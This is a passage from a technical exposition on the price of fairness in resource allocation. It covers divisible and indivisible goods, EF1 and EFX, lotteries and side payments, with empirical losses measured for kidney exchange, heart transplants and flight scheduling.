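Max-min fairness is more sensitive than envy-freeness when Ann's and Bob's utilities nearly mirror each other. At *b* = 0.02, the optimum gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0.98, so max-min fairness moves a little chocolate from Ann to Bob to make their utilities equal. The price of max-min fairness is therefore 1.01, while the price of envy-freeness is 1.

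The price can also be 1 without symmetry. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a result by Chakrabarty and co-authors about utility sets called polymatroids, which limit the total utility of every group of agents in a particular way. All Pareto efficient allocations in a polymatroid have the same total utility. For example, suppose two data flows share a link with a capacity of 1, and other equipment limits the first flow to 0.3 and the second to 0.9. The problem is not symmetric because the flows have different maxima, but any allocation that leaves no usable capacity idle has a total of 1, including the Nash and max-min allocations. Bertsimas and colleagues consider polymatroids too restrictive to cover many practical problems.

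### When sharing destroys value

The averaging argument relies on a convex utility set, and symmetry is no substitute for convexity. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with only three options. The planner can give everything to the first player, give everything to the second, or split the resources equally. A player who gets everything has a utility of 1, but a player who gets half has only a small utility ε. The utility set is

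$$\{(1, 0),\ (0, 1),\ (\varepsilon, \varepsilon)\}$$

Consider a symmetric problem in which two agents can receive utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (ε, ε), with ε below 1/2. The highest possible total is 1, while the max-min rule gives the equal split, with a total of 2ε. The loss is 1 − 2ε, which is 80% for ε = 0.1 and approaches 100% as ε shrinks. Maximising the product of utilities also gives the equal split, since the other two products are zero. Bertsimas and colleagues mention wireless networks as a practical example, because phones that transmit at the same time can interfere severely with each other.

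If ε were 1/2 or more, the equal split would be optimal and the price of fairness would be 1. The price is high here only because splitting the resources destroys most of their value.

Increasing returns have the same effect on divisible goods. Suppose *n* agents share one unit of a good, and each agent's utility is the square of the amount it gets. Giving everything to one agent yields the highest total utility, which is 1. Envy-freeness requires equal amounts, so the fair total is at most $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. The price of fairness is therefore *n*, even though the agents are identical and the good is divisible. If utilities were additive, identical agents would have a price of 1.

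Vaccines are a real example of increasing returns. Each dose protects the person who gets it and also makes the disease less likely to spread, and once enough people are immune, an epidemic cannot start. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, studied how to divide a limited stock between separate populations so that the fewest people catch the disease. If a share *v* of a population has had a fully effective vaccine, the share *z* that becomes infected satisfies

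$$z = (1 - v)\left(1 - e^{-R_0 z}\right)$$

where $R_0$ is the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune.

Consider two identical cities of 100,000 people with no contact between them, an $R_0$ of 2 and 50,000 doses. Giving all the doses to one city immunizes half its population, which is just enough to prevent an epidemic there, while about 79,700 people in the other city become infected. Splitting the doses equally causes about 43,700 infections in each city, or 87,400 in total. If utility is the number of people who escape infection, the optimum is 120,300 and the equal split reaches 112,600. The price of fairness is 1.07, a loss of 6.4%.

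Keeling and Shattock found that it is often optimal to vaccinate one population and exclude the others, but wrote that most people would consider this highly unacceptable. This conflict between optimality and fairness became weaker when they made their model more realistic. If infection can pass between the populations, or if each includes groups with different risks, the best policy spreads the vaccine more evenly.

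*Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* (Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues, 2023) compares all possible splits of a vaccine between two populations. If the populations are identical, the split hardly matters when there are very few doses. Concentrating the vaccine helps when there is enough to bring one population close to its immunity threshold, and an equal split is best when there is nearly enough for both. The advantage of an unequal split was typically small, and it vanished or reversed in settings closer to a real pandemic. An unequal split is also risky if the planner misjudges how easily the disease spreads. The non-convex example of Bertsimas and colleagues shows how large the loss from fairness could be in principle, but for vaccines the models suggest it is usually modest.

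### When a proportionally fair allocation exists

Nicosia and colleagues prove that if a symmetric problem has a proportionally fair allocation, that allocation gives all agents the same utility and maximizes total utility. The result does not require convexity.

The proof starts from the defining inequality: for any other possible utilities $v$, the ratios $v_i/u_i$ add up to at most *n*. Suppose two agents had different utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Since the problem is symmetric, the planner could swap these two utilities and leave everyone else's unchanged. The other *n* − 2 ratios would each be 1, so the definition would require

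$$\frac{u_2}{u_1} + \frac{u_1}{u_2} \le 2$$

But a positive number plus its reciprocal is greater than 2 unless the number is 1, so all agents must have the same utility, *U*/*n*, where *U* is the total. For any utilitarian optimum $v$, the ratios $v_i/(U/n)$ add up to at most *n*, so the sum of the $v_i$ is at most *U*. The fair allocation therefore achieves the highest possible total utility.

The converse is also true. If some optimum gives every agent the same positive utility *U*/*n*, then for any other achievable utilities $v$, the ratios of $v$ to the optimal utilities add up to *n* times the total of $v$ divided by *U*. This is at most *n* because *U* is the highest total. In a symmetric problem, a proportionally fair allocation therefore exists exactly when the planner can divide the highest total equally. Convexity guarantees that this is possible, but without it the planner has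 to check whether an equal division exists.

Nicosia and colleagues also studied a symmetric problem in which an equal division is often impossible. In this version of their container problem, two agents share one set of items, and the planner decides which items to pack and which agent gets each. The problem is symmetric because the agents can always swap bundles.

Suppose the items have sizes 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.01. Packing the 0.8 and one 0.2 gives the highest total, 1, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The max-min rule leaves out the large item and packs everything else, so each agent gets 0.21. This raises the lower utility by 0.01 but reduces the total by 58%, to 0.42.

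The largest possible loss depends on the size of the largest item. The next table shows the worst-case losses from maximising the lowest utility when the agents share one set of items and when each agent has its own set. The second case is generally not symmetric.

| Largest item allowed | Separate items | Shared items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 88.9% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 60% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 33.3% |
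| 1/2 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% to 10% |

Symmetry lowers the worst-case loss from fairness for most sizes but does not eliminate it. Small items reduce the loss more than symmetry does. With any number of agents, an allocation leaves out an item only when the item no longer fits in the container. If no item is larger than 0.1, the container is at least 90% full whenever an item is left out, so the loss is at most 10%. As the items become smaller, the problem becomes more like one with a divisible good, and the loss approaches zero.

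### Restoring a zero price with a lottery

If agents care only about expected utility, a planner can make any utility set convex by using lotteries. In the example with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε), tossing a coin to decide who gets everything gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2, for a total of 1, so the loss is zero. Both agents also prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed ε, since ε is less than 1/2. With the five items, tossing a coin for the 0.8 and giving the loser the 0.2 raises each agent's expected utility from 0.21 to 0.5.

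Allowing lotteries over allocations extends the result to every symmetric problem. The expected utilities that lotteries can achieve form a convex, symmetric set, so the averaging argument applies. Where the proof averaged the exchanged optima, the lottery picks each of them with equal probability.

A lottery does not help when the utility set is already convex. In the square-root example, giving both resources to the winner of a coin toss would give each player an expected utility of 0.71, while an equal split gives each a certain utility of 1.

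If the same problem comes up repeatedly, the agents can take turns instead of randomizing. For example, two transmitters that would interfere with each other can alternate, which gives each an average utility of 1/2.

The main objection to lotteries is that envy returns after the draw. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) points out that giving all the goods to one randomly chosen agent is envy-free before the draw, because every agent has the same chance of being chosen. Afterwards, one agent has everything and the others have nothing, which *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) calls highly unfair. A coin toss would also not resolve Keeling and Shattock's concern about vaccines, since one city would still go without.

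The strength of this objection depends on the alternatives. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) compares two cases. If two agents want a single item, one must go without, and a lottery at least gives both a fair chance. If there are two items, awarding both in one lottery also gives each agent a fair chance, but the result is unfair because the planner could have given each agent one item.

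This suggests answering the objection by drawing lots only between outcomes that are close to fair. *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026) gives an example in which Alice gets five goods and Bob six. If the eleven goods are identical, tossing a coin for the extra one makes the division fair beforehand and leaves a difference of one good afterwards. The coin toss does not reduce the total either, because both people value every good equally.

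Freeman and colleagues prove that something similar is always possible for indivisible goods and additive utilities, even when the problem is not symmetric. They construct a lottery that is exactly envy-free before the draw and always produces an EF1 allocation, meaning that removing one good from an envied bundle would end the envy. Their method adapts an older procedure in which all agents consume their favourite remaining goods at the same speed. The share of a good that an agent consumes becomes the agent's probability of receiving it, and the method turns these probabilities into a lottery over allocations of whole goods.

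The extra protection can reduce efficiency. Freeman and colleagues show that in some problems no lottery can be envy-free before the draw, satisfy EF1 after every draw and also be Pareto efficient in expected utilities. A lottery can be both efficient and envy-free before the draw if it meets a weaker guarantee afterwards.

The conflict is sharpest in the example of Bertsimas and colleagues, because only the equal split gives both players something. If the planner chooses it with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin to decide who gets everything, the expected loss is *q*(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, always choosing the equal split loses 80% of the maximum total utility, and choosing it half of the time loses 40% on average. Someone who judges fairness by the players' prospects before the draw would set *q* to 0 and lose nothing, while someone who judges it by what the players end up with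 would have to set *q* to 1 and accept the full loss.

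## When goods cannot be divided

Most of the bounds so far assume that agents can share a good in fractions, or can at least share the chance of getting it. If two heirs inherit one house that must go whole to one of them, no allocation is envy-free, so the price of envy-freeness is undefined. Researchers either leave such problems out, as Caragiannis and colleagues did, or use a weaker fairness rule that some allocation always meets.

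### The early bounds

Even when a fair allocation exists, the price can be high. Suppose Nora and Sam inherit three things, and each values the whole estate at 100:

| | House | Piano | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Sam | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The total is highest, at 148, when Nora gets the piano, Sam gets the boat and either of them gets the house. But the heir without the house then has 49 and envies the other. The only envy-free allocations give one heir the house and the other both the piano and the boat, for a total of 100. The price of fairness is therefore 148/100, or 1.48. If the heirs could split the house equally, each would have 74 and the price would be 1.

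Changing the 49s to numbers closer to 50 brings the price closer to 3/2. No two-agent problem has a higher price, because the bound of *n* − 1/2 that Caragiannis and colleagues proved for envy-freeness with divisible goods also holds here. For *n* agents, a similar argument limits the price of proportionality to *n* − 1 + 1/*n*, and they showed that this bound is exact. For ten agents it is 9.1, compared with 1.88 for divisible goods. They found that the worst-case price of envy-freeness for indivisible goods also grows in proportion to *n*.

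Leaving problems out makes these figures hard to interpret. If both heirs value the house at 51 and their favourite of the other two things at 48, neither can reach 50 without the house. No envy-free allocation exists, so the problem drops out of the class, although it has hardly changed. Bei and colleagues describe another oddity. Envy-freeness is stricter than proportionality, but its price need not be as high, because a problem with a proportional allocation and no envy-free one counts only towards the price of proportionality. The problem that proves the bound of *n* − 1 + 1/*n* is an example.

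It can also be hard to tell whether a problem belongs to the class. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022, *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*). If two agents have identical values, for example, an envy-free allocation exists exactly when the goods can be split into two sets of equal value, and deciding whether they can is a well-known hard problem.

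### Three weaker rules

Most later work uses one of three substitutes:

- An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy would end after removing some single good from the envied bundle.
- An allocation is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if any envy would end whichever good one removed, including the one that the envious agent values least.
- An agent's maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself by dividing the goods into *n* bundles and keeping the worst one. The maximin-share rule gives every agent at least this much.

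The second version of the estate, with values of 51, 48 and 1, shows how the three rules differ. The optimum gives Nora the house and the piano and Sam the boat, for a total of 147. Sam has 48 and values Nora's bundle at 52. The allocation is EF1 because removing the house would end his envy, but it is not EFX because he would still envy Nora if only the piano were removed. Sam also gets one point less than his maximin share, which is 49 because he could put the house in one bundle and the piano and boat in the other. The best allocation under either of the stricter rules gives one heir only the house, for a total of 100. The price is therefore 1 for EF1 and 1.47 for both EFX and the maximin share.

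EF1 allocations always exist. The agents can reach one by taking turns in a fixed order, each picking their favourite remaining good, until no goods are left. An agent never envies anyone who picks later in the order. If it envies an agent who picks earlier, removing that agent's first pick ends the envy, because the envious agent then picks before the other in every round.

When there are more than two agents, an allocation that gives every agent their maximin share may not exist, so researchers study allocations that guarantee each agent a fraction of that share. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020), in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, note that guaranteeing three quarters of the share is always possible and calculate the price of fairness for guaranteeing half of it.

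### Exact prices for two agents

With scaled utilities, the worst-case price of EF1 for two agents is exactly 8/7, or about 1.143. An example by Bei and colleagues comes arbitrarily close to it. Suppose Nora and Sam are dividing three paintings:

| | Painting 1 | Painting 2 | Painting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Sam | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The highest total is 132, with painting 1 going to Nora and the others to Sam. Nora values her own painting at 32 and Sam's bundle at 34 even with one painting removed, so the allocation narrowly fails EF1. To satisfy EF1, Sam has to give Nora a whole painting, which lowers the total to 116 and makes the price of fairness 1.138. The price approaches 8/7 as Nora's values for the three paintings become equal. If the paintings were divisible, Sam could end Nora's envy by giving her 53% of one painting, and the price would be 1.07.

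Li and colleagues proved that no two-agent problem has a higher price of fairness. If utilities are scaled so that each agent values all the goods together at 1, and Sam values the bundle he gets in the optimal allocation *y* more than Nora does, then the highest total utility is 1 + *y*. Giving everything to Nora would produce 1, and moving Sam's bundle to him adds *y*.

- If *y* is at least 1/2, both agents have at least half of their total value, so the optimum is envy-free.
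- If *y* is at most 1/3 and Nora's envy violates EF1, she divides Sam's goods into two sets, as evenly as she can by her own values. She takes the set that loses less of the surplus *y*, so the total is at least 1 + *y*/2. Removing one good from the other set would end her envy, since otherwise she could have made the split more even. The price is at most (1 + *y*)/(1 + *y*/2), which is 8/7 at *y* = 1/3.
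- If *y* is in between, either the optimum is already EF1 or Nora can divide Sam's goods into three sets and take one. The price is then at most 9/8.

If Sam now envies Nora too much, the planner hands goods back one at a time, or swaps the two bundles if both would prefer that. Neither step lowers the total.

For EFX, the worst-case price is 3/2, and the estate problem comes arbitrarily close to it. The upper bound comes from a version of "I cut, you choose". Each agent finds its most even split of the goods into two bundles, and the agent with the more even split cuts. The cutter cannot violate EFX, because if moving one good would still leave it envious, it could have cut more evenly. The chooser gets a bundle worth at least as much as the larger bundle in its own most even split, which is worth at least as much as the cutter's larger bundle. The two utilities therefore add up to at least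 1, while an optimum that is not envy-free has total utility below 3/2.

With unscaled utilities, the worst-case price is 2 for both rules. Suppose two identical goods are worth 100 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. The optimum is 200, but both rules require giving each agent one good, for a total of 101.

### The price of EF1 for many agents

Specialists and generalists again produce a high price in an example by Bei and colleagues, where 100 agents share 100 goods. Ten specialists each want a different set of ten goods and value each of them at 1/10, while ninety generalists value every good at 1/100. The optimum gives each specialist its ten goods, for a total of 10. If a generalist gets nothing, some other agent has at least two goods, and the generalist would still envy that agent after one was removed. EF1 therefore requires giving each generalist a good, which leaves only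 ten for the specialists. The best fair total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the price is 10/1.9 ≈ 5.26, the same as the worst case for 100 agents with divisible goods. Guaranteeing each agent half its maximin share has the same price here, because half a generalist's share is 1/200 and providing it takes a whole good.

The Nash allocation provided the matching upper bound for divisible goods, but it doesn't for indivisible goods. It is still EF1, though Bei and colleagues show that its price can grow in proportion to *n*. Taking turns has a worst-case price of exactly *n*.

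| Rule, scaled utilities | Two agents | *n* agents |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | 8/7 | order √*n* |
| EFX | 3/2 | order √*n* |
| Nash allocation | between 27/23 and 5/4 | order *n* |
| Max-min allocation | 3/2 | order *n* |
| Taking turns | 2 | *n* |

Barman and colleagues found an EF1 allocation that achieves √*n* by working with goods on a line:

1. Arrange the goods so that each agent's optimal bundle is one unbroken stretch, and give each agent its favourite good from its own stretch.
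2. If an agent prefers some stretch of unallocated goods to what it has, start at one end of that stretch and find the shortest part that any agent would prefer to its own bundle. Give that part to such an agent, who returns its old bundle. Removing the last good from the part would end everyone's envy of it, so the allocation remains EF1.
3. Repeat until nobody prefers an unallocated stretch. The process ends because each exchange makes one agent better off and nobody worse off.
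4. Hand out the remaining goods one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some agents envy each other in a circle, and passing their bundles around it makes them all better off.

After step 3, there are at most *n* allocated stretches and *n* + 1 unallocated ones. Their boundaries cut the optimal bundles into at most 3*n* + 1 pieces, so at most √*n* agents have an optimal bundle in more than 3√*n* pieces. These agents contribute at most √*n* to the optimum. Every other agent values each piece of its optimal bundle at no more than twice its current bundle. The agent values an unallocated piece at no more than its current bundle, and a piece that someone else holds at no more than its current bundle plus one good, which is worth no more to it than the favourite good it started with. The optimum is therefore at most 6√*n* times the EF1 total, plus √*n*.

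Some order of taking turns always gives a total of at least 1, so the best EF1 total is at least 1 and the price is at most 7√*n*. For 100 agents, the worst-case price is between 5.26 and 70. The simpler bound of *n* is lower for fewer than 49 agents, so the √*n* result describes how the price grows but is of little use for small groups.

Barman and colleagues prove that guaranteeing half the maximin share also has a price of order √*n*. With unscaled utilities, both prices are of order *n*. For example, if *n* agents share *n* goods, and one agent values each good at 100 while the others value each at 1, the optimum is 100*n*. A fair allocation must give each agent one good, so its total is 99 + *n*.

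### Whether EFX allocations always exist

Whether an EFX allocation always exists was one of the best-known open questions in fair division. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three agents and eight goods, which Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026 in *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World*. The counterexample does not settle the question for additive utilities, because its agents value the features that their goods cover and gain nothing from covering the same feature twice.

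Six of the eight goods come in three types, two of each, with one type for each agent. The other two are extra goods. Akrami and colleagues first chose values for pairs of goods that force every EFX allocation into a single pattern. They then raised each agent's value for certain sets of three goods, which ruled out that pattern without making any other allocation EFX. They found an early version with a computer solver and later wrote a proof checkable by hand. With three agents and seven goods or fewer, an EFX allocation always exists.

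An EFX allocation always exists for three agents with additive utilities. Whether one always exists for four or more was still open in October 2026, according to *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026). *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) lists other cases where one exists, such as four agents with at most nine goods, or any number of agents with at most three different sets of values. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) shows that an approximate version always exists, in which each agent values its own bundle at least 0.6477 times as highly as anyone else's bundle with any one good removed.

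Even when EFX allocations exist, they can all be inefficient. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* gives an example with four agents and nine goods in which every EFX allocation could be changed to make someone better off and no one worse off. The price of fairness in this example is above 1 for any welfare measure that increases with such changes.

Defining a price of EFX for many agents therefore requires an extra assumption. Li and colleagues let the planner leave goods unallocated, and the order-√*n* figure in the table depends on this. *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) instead studies problems with at most three more goods than agents, where an EFX allocation always exists. It finds that the price can still grow in proportion to *n* when utilities are unscaled. Suppose ten agents share eleven goods, and one agent values each good far more than the others do. The optimum gives that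 agent all eleven. Under EFX it can have at most two, because if it had three, one of the other nine would have nothing and would still envy it after a good was removed. The price is therefore close to 11/2.

The loss is much smaller if welfare is the geometric mean of the utilities, which ranks allocations in the same order as their product. Giving everything to one agent is no longer optimal, since the product is zero if anyone gets nothing. With *c* spare goods, Lim and colleagues prove that the price is at most 1 + *c*/*n*, or 1.3 for ten agents and three spare goods.

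### Indivisible chores and mixed items

When the items are chores, EF1 allows envy if removing one chore from the envious agent's own bundle would end it. Its worst-case price is 5/4 for two agents and has no upper limit for three or more. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that, for every number of agents from four up, an EFX allocation of chores may not exist, even with additive utilities. The case of three agents remains open.

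Mixing goods and chores removes the upper limit even for two agents, as Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, shows. Suppose two housemates divide twelve identical perks, eleven identical chores and one parking space:

| | Each perk (12) | Each chore (11) | Parking space | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Vic | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The optimum gives Uma all the perks and Vic all the chores and the parking space. Uma's utility is 24 and Vic's is −9, for a total of 15.

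Let *d* be the number of perks Uma gets minus the number of chores, with Vic keeping the parking space. Vic values Uma's bundle at *d* and his own at 3 − *d*, so the gap is 2*d* − 3. Removing one perk from her bundle or one chore from his reduces the gap by only 1, so *d* can be at most 2. The total is 2*d* + (3 − *d*) = 3 + *d*, so it is at most 5. If Uma gets the parking space instead, the best EF1 total is only 2. The price is 15/5 = 3, and with *k* chores and *k* + 1 perks it is (*k* + 4)/5, which grows without limit.

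Scaling does not prevent this. When all the items are goods, an agent who values them at 1 in total can never get more than 1. Here the perks and chores cancel out in each agent's total, which stays at 3 however many there are, while the optimum keeps growing.

### Finding the best EF1 allocation

The highest total is as easy to find as before, but the best fair total is much harder to find. For ten agents and twenty divisible goods, a linear programme with 200 variables finds the best envy-free allocation. If the goods are indivisible, there are 10²⁰ possible allocations, and every known method can require a very long search.

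*Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2020) collects the complexity results. Finding the EF1 allocation with the highest total utility is NP-hard even for two agents if utilities are unscaled. Checking whether some utilitarian optimum is EF1, which would make the price 1, can be done in polynomial time for two agents but is NP-complete for three or more. The problem is easier when there are few agents and the values are small whole numbers, such as points out of 100. For a fixed number of agents, there is an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers and only polynomially with the number of goods.

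For two agents, Bei and colleagues give a fast method that achieves at least 86.6% of the optimum. It moves goods to the agent with the lower utility in the same order as the ratio rule for divisible goods, but it moves each good whole and stops once the allocation is EF1 for that agent. On the three paintings, this finds the best EF1 allocation, with a total of 116.

### Paying instead of dividing

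A planner can also avoid the loss by letting the agents pay each other, if they value money equally and utilities are measured in it. Suppose the numbers in the second version of the estate are thousands of dollars. Nora takes the house and the piano, Sam takes the boat, and Nora pays Sam $2,000. Sam then has $50,000 of value. Nora's position is also worth $50,000 to him, since he values her things at $52,000 and she has paid $2,000. Nora would not swap either. The payment leaves the total at $147,000, so the price of fairness is 1, compared with 1.47 for EFX without payments.

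This works for any number of agents and goods. In a utilitarian optimum, let $e_{ij}$ be how much more agent *i* values agent *j*'s bundle than its own, which is negative if *i* prefers its own. We add these amounts along a chain of agents, from each agent to the next. If the chain returns to its starting point, the sum cannot be positive. Otherwise, giving each agent the next one's bundle would raise total utility above the optimum.

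Let $q_i$ be the largest sum along any chain that starts at agent *i*, counting a chain with no steps as zero. Each agent *i* receives a payment of $q_i$. One such chain goes from *i* to *j* and then follows *j*'s best chain, so $q_i \ge e_{ij} + q_j$. Agent *i* therefore values its own bundle and payment at least as much as *j*'s. Subtracting the average payment from each agent's payment makes the payments add up to zero without affecting envy.

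If a house is worth $300,000 to one heir and $200,000 to the other, the method gives it to the first heir, who pays the second $100,000. Any payment from $100,000 to $150,000 would prevent envy. The method fails if the first heir cannot raise the money.

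## How measured losses compare with the worst case

Researchers have measured the loss from fairness in several real and simulated problems, and it is usually far below the worst case. The table uses relative losses because most of these studies define the price of fairness that way.

| Problem | Agents | Fairness rule | Measured loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | up to about 200 patient-donor pairs | Hard-to-match patients first | 2.8% on average, 19% at most | no general bound |
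| Heart transplants | 128 classes of patient | Nash | 2.8% | 83% |
| | | Max-min | 5.5% | 97% |
| Air traffic, delay per flight | 4 airlines | Nash | 5.2% and 6.6% | 25% |
| | | Max-min | 5.6% and 8.5% | 36% |
| Air traffic, delay per passenger | 4 airlines | Nash | 21% and 23% | 34% |
| | | Max-min | 27% and 31% | 46% |
| Random problems, indivisible goods | 10 to 60 | EF1 | about 4% | 90% to 98% |

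The worst-case figures for hearts are based on every class having the same maximum achievable utility. The real maxima differ, which usually raises the worst case.

### Kidneys and hearts

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they cannot accept. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors in groups of two or three, or in chains that start with a donor who is not paired with a patient. "Highly sensitised" patients would reject the kidneys of at least 80% of donors. Few swaps can include them, so a programme that maximises total utility tends to leave them unmatched.

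Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, calculated the loss from putting these patients first in 73 matching rounds of the US national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), between October 2010 and August 2013. For each round, they compared the highest total with the best total among the matchings that include as many highly sensitised patients as possible. About half of the rounds had no loss. The average loss was 2.8% of the points that UNOS uses to value transplants, and the largest was 19%. The number of patients matched fell by 4.1% on average, or about half a patient per round, and by a third in the worst round. UNOS already gave highly sensitised patients extra weight, which may be why the loss is smaller in points than in patients.

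Dickerson and colleagues also proved that in a very large random pool the loss is at most 2/33, or 6.1%, and about 1.5% with US blood types. The loss in such a pool comes only from prioritising highly sensitised patients with blood type O whose donors have type AB. These patients can accept only type O kidneys, and their donors can give only to AB patients. Matching one such pair means leaving out another pair, but few pairs are of this kind because only about 4% of Americans have type AB. Real rounds can lose more because they are small. If a round can match only three patients, matching one fewer is a loss of a third.

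In *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation*, Hasankhani (2020) simulated the US waiting list, grouping patients by health, age, blood type and whether they had a mechanical heart pump. Hasankhani measured utility in quality-adjusted days of life, which count a day in poor health as less than a full day.

| Policy | Total (millions of days) | Loss | Worst-off class (days per patient) | Hearts to the sickest patients | Hearts to patients over 50 |
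|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 165.1 | | 115 | 18% | 49% |
| Nash | 160.5 | 2.8% | 119 | 29% | 44% |
| Max-min | 156.0 | 5.5% | 133 | 41% | 62% |
| Existing UNOS policy | 152.4 | 7.7% | 117 | 49% | 65% |

Hasankhani's text gives the losses as about 2% and 6%, but they are 2.8% and 5.5% when calculated from the totals. The journal version, Hasankhani and Khademi's *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules* (2022), helps explain why the Nash rule loses so little. The rule still gives the better hearts to the patients who can expect the most quality-adjusted life.

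The losses of 2.8% and 5.5% are measured against an ideal that nobody was using. Switching from the existing policy to either fair rule would have increased total utility and given the worst-off class a better result.

### Flight delays

In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas and colleagues rescheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines on two days when bad weather disrupted US air traffic. An airline's utility is the number of minutes of delay it saves compared with current practice, which gives priority to flights in the order of the original schedule. These are the savings for 13 May 2005:

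| | Highest total | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 0 | 892.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 2,250 | 1,215 | 967.5 |
| Total | 4,230 | 3,952.5 | 3,870 |

The Nash rule loses 6.6% and the max-min rule 8.5%. The worst-case bounds for four agents with equal maximum utilities are 25% and 36%, respectively. These bounds apply because the airlines' maximum savings were almost equal on both days, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5% of the average.

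The losses were three to five times larger when Bertsimas and colleagues counted the minutes passengers lost instead of the minutes flights lost. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so the allocation with the highest total gave them all the savings. Under the max-min rule, airlines 3 and 4 lost between 1.7 and 1.9 passenger-minutes for each one that airlines 1 and 2 gained. The bounds for equal maximum utilities no longer apply, because two airlines have a maximum of 1.6 and two have a maximum of 1. For these maxima, the exact formulas of Cao and colleagues give bounds of 34% for the Nash rule and 46% for max-min. The measured losses were about two thirds of these bounds.

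### Why the worst case is rare

The worst case requires an unusual combination of agents, which for four agents under the Nash rule is two specialists and two generalists. For airlines, this would mean that two of them use twice as much of the scarce capacity as the other two to save the same number of minutes. Large airlines that fly similar schedules are unlikely to differ so much. When agents get about the same utility from a resource, moving it between them hardly changes total utility.

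When jobs share a machine, swapping two neighbouring jobs raises the sum of all completion times by at most the difference in their lengths, so jobs of similar length can change places with little effect on that sum, whoever owns them. Agnetis, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Price of fairness in two-agent single-machine scheduling problems*, studied the worst case for two agents. In later experiments, Agnetis, Benini and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-off between utility and fairness in two-agent single-machine scheduling*, found that a very fair schedule usually sacrifices very little total utility. Liu and Salari (2024), in *Fairness in accessibility of public service facilities*, report a similar result for locating public facilities in Buffalo, where the max-min rule improved measures of fairness by up to 98% with a relatively limited effect on overall service.

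Random problems tend to have small losses for the same reason. Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty (2026), in *FAIRFORMER*, generated 10,000 problems with 10 to 60 agents and at most 60 indivisible goods, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to allocate the goods, then moved goods between agents until the allocation was EF1. Three versions of the network kept between 95.6% and 95.9% of the highest possible total on average. The best EF1 allocation keeps at least as much, so the average loss from requiring EF1 is at most about 4%.

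With values drawn this way, the two agents who value a good most usually value it almost equally. The average gap between them is 1/*n* of the highest value, or a tenth for ten agents. Giving the good to the second agent instead of the first therefore loses little utility, and the loss shrinks as the number of agents grows, whereas the worst-case loss rises. Real preferences need not follow this pattern, so a small loss on random problems is weak evidence that the loss will be small on a real one.

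Large losses occur when a fairness rule forces the planner to use resources where they do very little good. Most planned kidney swaps never lead to a transplant, for example because a final medical test fails. When Dickerson and colleagues repeated their calculation with chances of failure that varied widely between swaps, some rounds lost nearly 100%. Suppose the only swap that includes a highly sensitised patient has a 1% chance of success and needs a donor who could otherwise take part in a swap with a 90% chance. If each swap would provide two transplants, putting the sensitised patient first reduces the expected number from 1.8 to 0.02, a loss of 99%.

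### Choosing between the highest total and max-min

A planner does not have to choose between the Nash and max-min allocations, because the α-fairness family includes a range of rules between them. For *n* agents with equal maxima and a convex utility set, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss}_\alpha \ \le\ 1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x}$$

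Here *x* is the number of specialists in the worst case, except that it need not be a whole number.

They also calculate the opposite loss, which they call the price of efficiency. This is the percentage by which the lowest utility falls below its max-min level. It is at most

$$1 - \min_{\varepsilon \le x \le 1} \frac{(n-1)\,x + x^{1-\alpha}}{n-1+x^{1-\alpha}}$$

where *x* is the utility of the worst-off agent when all the others have 1, and ε is the smallest *x* at which that agent could still reach 1 if the planner served it alone. For example, suppose four agents share one resource, and the fourth needs four times as much of it as the others for each unit of utility. The Nash rule gives the first three a utility of 1 and the fourth 0.25. The max-min rule gives all four 0.57, so the Nash rule costs the fourth agent 56% of its max-min level.

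The table compares both bounds for four agents with the measured losses on 13 May 2005, counting delay per flight.

| α | Total, worst case | Worst-off agent, worst case | Total, measured | Worst-off airline, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest total) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% | 5.0% | 17% |
| 1 (Nash) | 25% | 56% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
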